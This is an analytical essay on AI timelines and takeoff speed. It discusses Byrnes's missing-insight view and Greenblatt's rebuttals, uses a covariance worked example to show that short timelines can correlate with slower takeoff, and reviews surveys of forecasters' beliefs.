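Byrnes thinks intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His main evidence is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he takes to be roughly one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The plan for the whole brain fits in a small genome. With no change to that plan, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, which have little to do with what the brain evolved for. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so on this view at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

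Yudkowsky made a similar argument from the genome in 2008, but he relied on self-improvement to explain why takeoff would be fast, and Byrnes does not. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first brain-like AI that does anything impressive and superintelligence. He says the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. He guesses that his own scenario will take two years at most to get from one to the other, and that a single training run might be enough.

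He bases this on how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model imitates human text, which makes it useful quickly but, Byrnes thinks, can't take it far beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. For years it would be worse than language models and get little attention. By the time it overtook language models, it would have got past every obstacle Byrnes can think of, and more speed, more copies and longer training would take it well beyond human ability.

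Byrnes also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train such an AI, with about a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. That is roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, within the range that Cotra's market argument ruled out in 2020. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but he lists some that did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These are weak evidence, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year looking for them.

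His reasons for the date don't depend on the 30 person-years. He argues that his new kind of AI could arrive soon because language models went from nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and because it wouldn't have to wait for huge data centers. It could also arrive late, because a simple idea can take decades to find. His view therefore treats the arrival date and the speed of takeoff as separate questions, as the toy model of missing insights did.

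### Why a missing idea might still arrive gradually

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied under Byrnes's post that a new method works badly before it works well. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far larger cluster to train a less efficient version that automates much of AI research. Developers could also combine early versions with language models, which would make the new method part of the existing trend.

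Greenblatt doubted that a simple core would be quick to develop. He thought a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, yet building them took years of research. Go programs also did not quickly surpass people once they played well. He estimated that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from skilled play to play far better than any human's. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes between one and a half and two and a half years. By Byrnes's estimate, though, 300 times as much compute is only 300 gaming cards, which a laboratory could supply at once. The disagreement therefore depends on how efficient the first working version is.

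Another reader argued that evolution keeps a change only if it helps straight away, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts, perhaps 20, that were each useful when they appeared. On this view, researchers might have to discover them one by one. Someone else answered that people who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't run until the last piece is in. Byrnes replied that parts that help an animal need not let an AI do anything language models can't already do. By that argument, as language models improve, a new method has to do more before anyone notices it, which leaves less warning.

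Greenblatt expects fairly continuous progress even if language models aren't the route to AGI. He gave about a 65% chance that they would be the main route if AGI arrives before 2035, but said this figure had little effect on his forecast of a takeoff lasting from six months to a few years. He gave a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress would occur before AI can fully automate AI research. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s, or the equivalent, would go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence within two weeks, ahead of better-funded groups. So a person can think that AGI requires a new idea and still expect that idea to arrive as a series of improvements.

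One commenter thought that the success of language models was the only reason anyone had very short timelines. Neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, and the commenter saw no particular reason to expect it to do so within ten years if language models stalled. Greenblatt answered that a training run with about as much computation as a human lifetime, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, cost around $200,000 at the time and would cost about $30,000 in five years, which would let many more people experiment at that scale. But he put the chance of AGI within a decade at only about 20% if progress in language models fizzled out.

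### What language models had done by late 2026

Byrnes predicted that language models would remain research aids, in the same class as code editors and search engines, and would never become autonomous researchers. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress is hard to reconcile with putting them in that class. Whether they will become autonomous researchers is still open, since OpenAI's agents often fail at research tasks and no new methods appeared in TasteVal.

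One of his analogies looks weaker now. To explain why nobody had found the core of intelligence, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved despite a $1 million prize. He thought it might have stayed unproved even if companies had spent billions of dollars on it, and that a proof might look elegant in hindsight. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

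Mathematicians went 167 years without solving the problem, which supports Byrnes's point that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery. The proof found so far is inelegant, though a short one may still exist. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages.

How Alpöge found the proof matters more for timelines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he steered the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A language model under a person's direction therefore supplied an important idea for a problem people had failed to solve. If language models can do the same for theories of learning, they could bring forward the discovery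 of Byrnes's missing idea. Byrnes considered this possibility in 2025 and thought it unlikely.

Byrnes hasn't changed his mind about the limits of language models. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he argues that a model learns something from every token it imitates, whereas reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. One reader took him to mean that reinforcement learning may mostly make a model better at choosing when to use strategies it already has. The Riemann proof doesn't refute this, because a new proof can be built from old techniques. Byrnes says language models will never, for example, found a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. The measurements from METR and OpenAI don't test for that.

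### How two routes to AGI can reverse the link

Someone unsure whether Byrnes is right has to consider at least two routes to AGI, through a missing insight or through scaling. Their belief about the route affects both their timeline and the takeoff they expect. The law of total covariance, a standard result in probability, shows how these beliefs combine.

Let T be the number of years until AGI and L the length of takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. The covariance of T and L is positive if longer waits tend to go with longer takeoffs. That is the old pairing, since shorter waits then go with shorter takeoffs. A negative covariance means that the sooner AGI comes, the slower takeoff tends to be. If R is the route, then

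Cov(T, L) = E[Cov(T, L | R)] + Cov(E[T | R], E[L | R])

where E means "average" and the vertical bar means "given". In words, the overall link is the average link within each route plus the link between the routes' averages.

Suppose that each route has a probability of one half, with these invented averages:

| Route | Years to AGI | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Missing insight | 15 | 0.2 years |
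| Scaling | 8 | 3 years |

With two routes, the link between the averages is the product of the two probabilities, the difference in dates and the difference in takeoff lengths:

0.5 × 0.5 × (15 − 8) × (0.2 − 3) = −4.9

The correlation between early arrival and fast takeoff is negative because early arrival is evidence for scaling, the route with the slower takeoff. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come from scaling or from a missing insight, and has a 40% chance of arriving within five years if the route is scaling but 15% if it is the insight. If AGI does arrive within five years, the probability that scaling was the route rises from 50% to 73%.

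Within each route, the link may well be positive, as it is in Davidson's model when the difficulty of AGI is uncertain. If the correlation between the date of AGI and the length of takeoff is a moderate 0.5 on both routes, the covariance on each route is 0.5 times the product of the two standard deviations. On the insight route, standard deviations of 10 years for the date and 0.2 years for takeoff length give a covariance of 1. On the scaling route, 5 years and 2 years give a covariance of 5. The average is 3, and adding the covariance between routes, −4.9, gives a total of −1.9.

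Shorter timelines go with faster takeoff on either route alone, but for someone who doesn't know the route, they are weakly associated with slower takeoff (the overall correlation is about −0.11).

### When the sign changes

Other numbers give other answers. Each row below changes one thing about the example:

| Change | Average link within routes | Link between routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
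| None | 3.0 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| The insight route has a probability of only 10% | 4.6 | −1.8 | +2.8 |
| The insight route also averages 8 years | 3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| The insight route averages 5 years | 3.0 | +2.1 | +5.1 |
| Every takeoff by scaling is one-sixth as long | 0.9 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Scaling averages 50 years, with a 10-year takeoff | 3.0 | +85.8 | +88.8 |

The last row resembles a view that was easy to hold before GPT-3. If the alternative to a few missing insights was decades of work on many small pieces, as Hanson's picture suggested, then anyone who came to believe in the missing insights had reason to expect AGI both sooner and more suddenly. The old pairing therefore depended on both the key-insight view and the assumption that, without a decisive insight, AGI would be far away and gradual. Someone who accepted Kurzweil's forecast of smooth progress to human-level AI by 2029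 had much less reason to link short timelines with fast takeoff.

GPT-3 undermined that extra assumption. Once scaling looked like the quicker route to AGI, believing that AGI required a missing insight became a reason to expect it later, as it is for Byrnes. His opinion about how sudden AGI would be didn't have to change.

The middle rows describe ways the pairing could return. If language models find the missing idea themselves, the insight route may be no further away than scaling, and the negative term disappears. If automated AI research makes takeoff by scaling almost as fast as takeoff by insight, the difference between the routes matters less. The link is also positive for people who are nearly sure of the route, because they would learn little about it from the date. With these numbers, the total is negative only if the insight route's probability is between about 27% and 93%.

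The link within the insight route could also be negative, because there would be more unused chips if the discovery came later. That would lower the total further.

A different definition of takeoff can also reverse the result. Suppose language models can do 20% of cognitive tasks in five years, whichever route leads to AGI. On Davidson's measure, takeoff by scaling then lasts three years, from year 5 to year 8. Takeoff by insight lasts ten years, from year 5 to year 15, even if the new kind of AI goes from useless to superintelligent in a month. Byrnes calls his scenario a very sharp takeoff, but it would count as a slow one on this measure. The link between the routes is now 0.5 × 0.5 × 7 × 7, or about +12.

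For the same reason, evidence that AGI will arrive sooner does not by itself show how fast takeoff will be. If language models are speeding up research more than expected, AGI is closer and more likely to come from scaling, which favors a takeoff of years over one of weeks. If a small group has worked out how the cortex learns, AGI is also closer, but takeoff will probably be very fast.

### What people believe about both

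Whether people actually hold the two beliefs together is a separate question, and there is little data on it. *Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) compared answers from AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. One comparison was between the probability they gave to human-level AI within 20 years and the probability that AI vastly smarter than people would follow within two years. Another was between the date by which they gave human-level AI even odds and the probability that technology would then advance ten times as fast within two years. Neither pair looked correlated.

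That was a spot check, and Heninger gave no figures. Many of the researchers may never have thought about takeoff before the survey asked, and a real link can be missed when answers are hasty. He would have preferred a survey of AI safety researchers, whose views on timelines and takeoff seemed to him more closely linked.

In a comment on Heninger's essay, Kokotajlo said he was surprised that people's views on timelines and takeoff weren't more strongly correlated. He thought they should be, because he expected the effect of AGI's difficulty on both to outweigh the opposite effect Christiano had described. As he remembered it, Christiano agreed that AGI by 2030 would probably mean a very fast takeoff.

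*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* reports median dates of 2035 for AGI and 2038.5 for the singularity on the Effective Altruism Forum. On LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, the medians were 2030 and 2040. The group that expected AGI sooner had the longer gap between the two events, at ten years rather than three and a half. But medians don't show which dates each person paired, and two groups are too few to establish a pattern.

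A survey of US national security professionals by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave the opposite impression. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. At least as a group, they hold the old pairing of short timelines and fast takeoff. The survey doesn't show whether respondents with later dates expected a slower takeoff, so it can't show a correlation either.

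Metaculus forecasts, which anyone can submit, show a similar gap. The median date for a "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than AGI, was September 2027. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021) covers the time from there to superintelligence. Its median was about 30 months, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years. Many of the people who made one forecast may not have made the other.

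A question about takeoff speed conditional on when AGI arrives would be more useful. Metaculus has a similar question about existential risk, and its forecasters put the risk at 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrives in the 2030s. A faster takeoff could be one reason for the difference, but so could having less time to prepare. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* conditions takeoff on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, but it gives no matching forecast for a later date such as 2037.

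### Shared reasons and shared company

Even a clear correlation among AI safety researchers would not show what caused it. Heninger worried that people form a general sense of doom and answer particular questions to match, much as someone who likes a brand assumes that all its products are good. Richard Korzekwa answered that one belief could support several others for good reasons. If ordinary research will stumble into AGI with little warning, both short timelines and a fast takeoff make sense. But he noticed that the same people also tended to think that narrow AI hardly matters and that early accidents won't change anyone's behavior. He didn't see why those views should follow, which suggests that people partly adopt these views from those around them.

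*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. The arguments in that research may have persuaded its readers, or people who were already worried may have been more likely to read it.

A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. Whether this helps explain the old pairing depends on which people one compares. Imagine 400 people, with 100 holding each combination of short or long timelines and fast or slow takeoff, so that the two beliefs are unrelated. If everyone with long timelines who expects a slow takeoff goes to work on something else, 300 people remain. Among them, only half of those with short timelines expect a fast takeoff, while all of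 those with long timelines do.

Within the field, people who expect AGI sooner now tend to expect a slower takeoff. But people who stayed in the field are more likely than those who left to expect AGI soon, and also more likely to expect a fast takeoff. An outsider could easily conclude that these two beliefs go together, even though nobody in the field had ever inferred one from the other.

A better survey could separate these explanations by asking each person how long takeoff would last if AGI arrived in 2030 and if it arrived in 2045. Since both answers would come from the same person, differences in who joined the field or what they had read couldn't explain a gap between the answers. Asking which route to AGI the person had in mind for each date would show whether they expected a different kind of AI or the same kind at a different pace.
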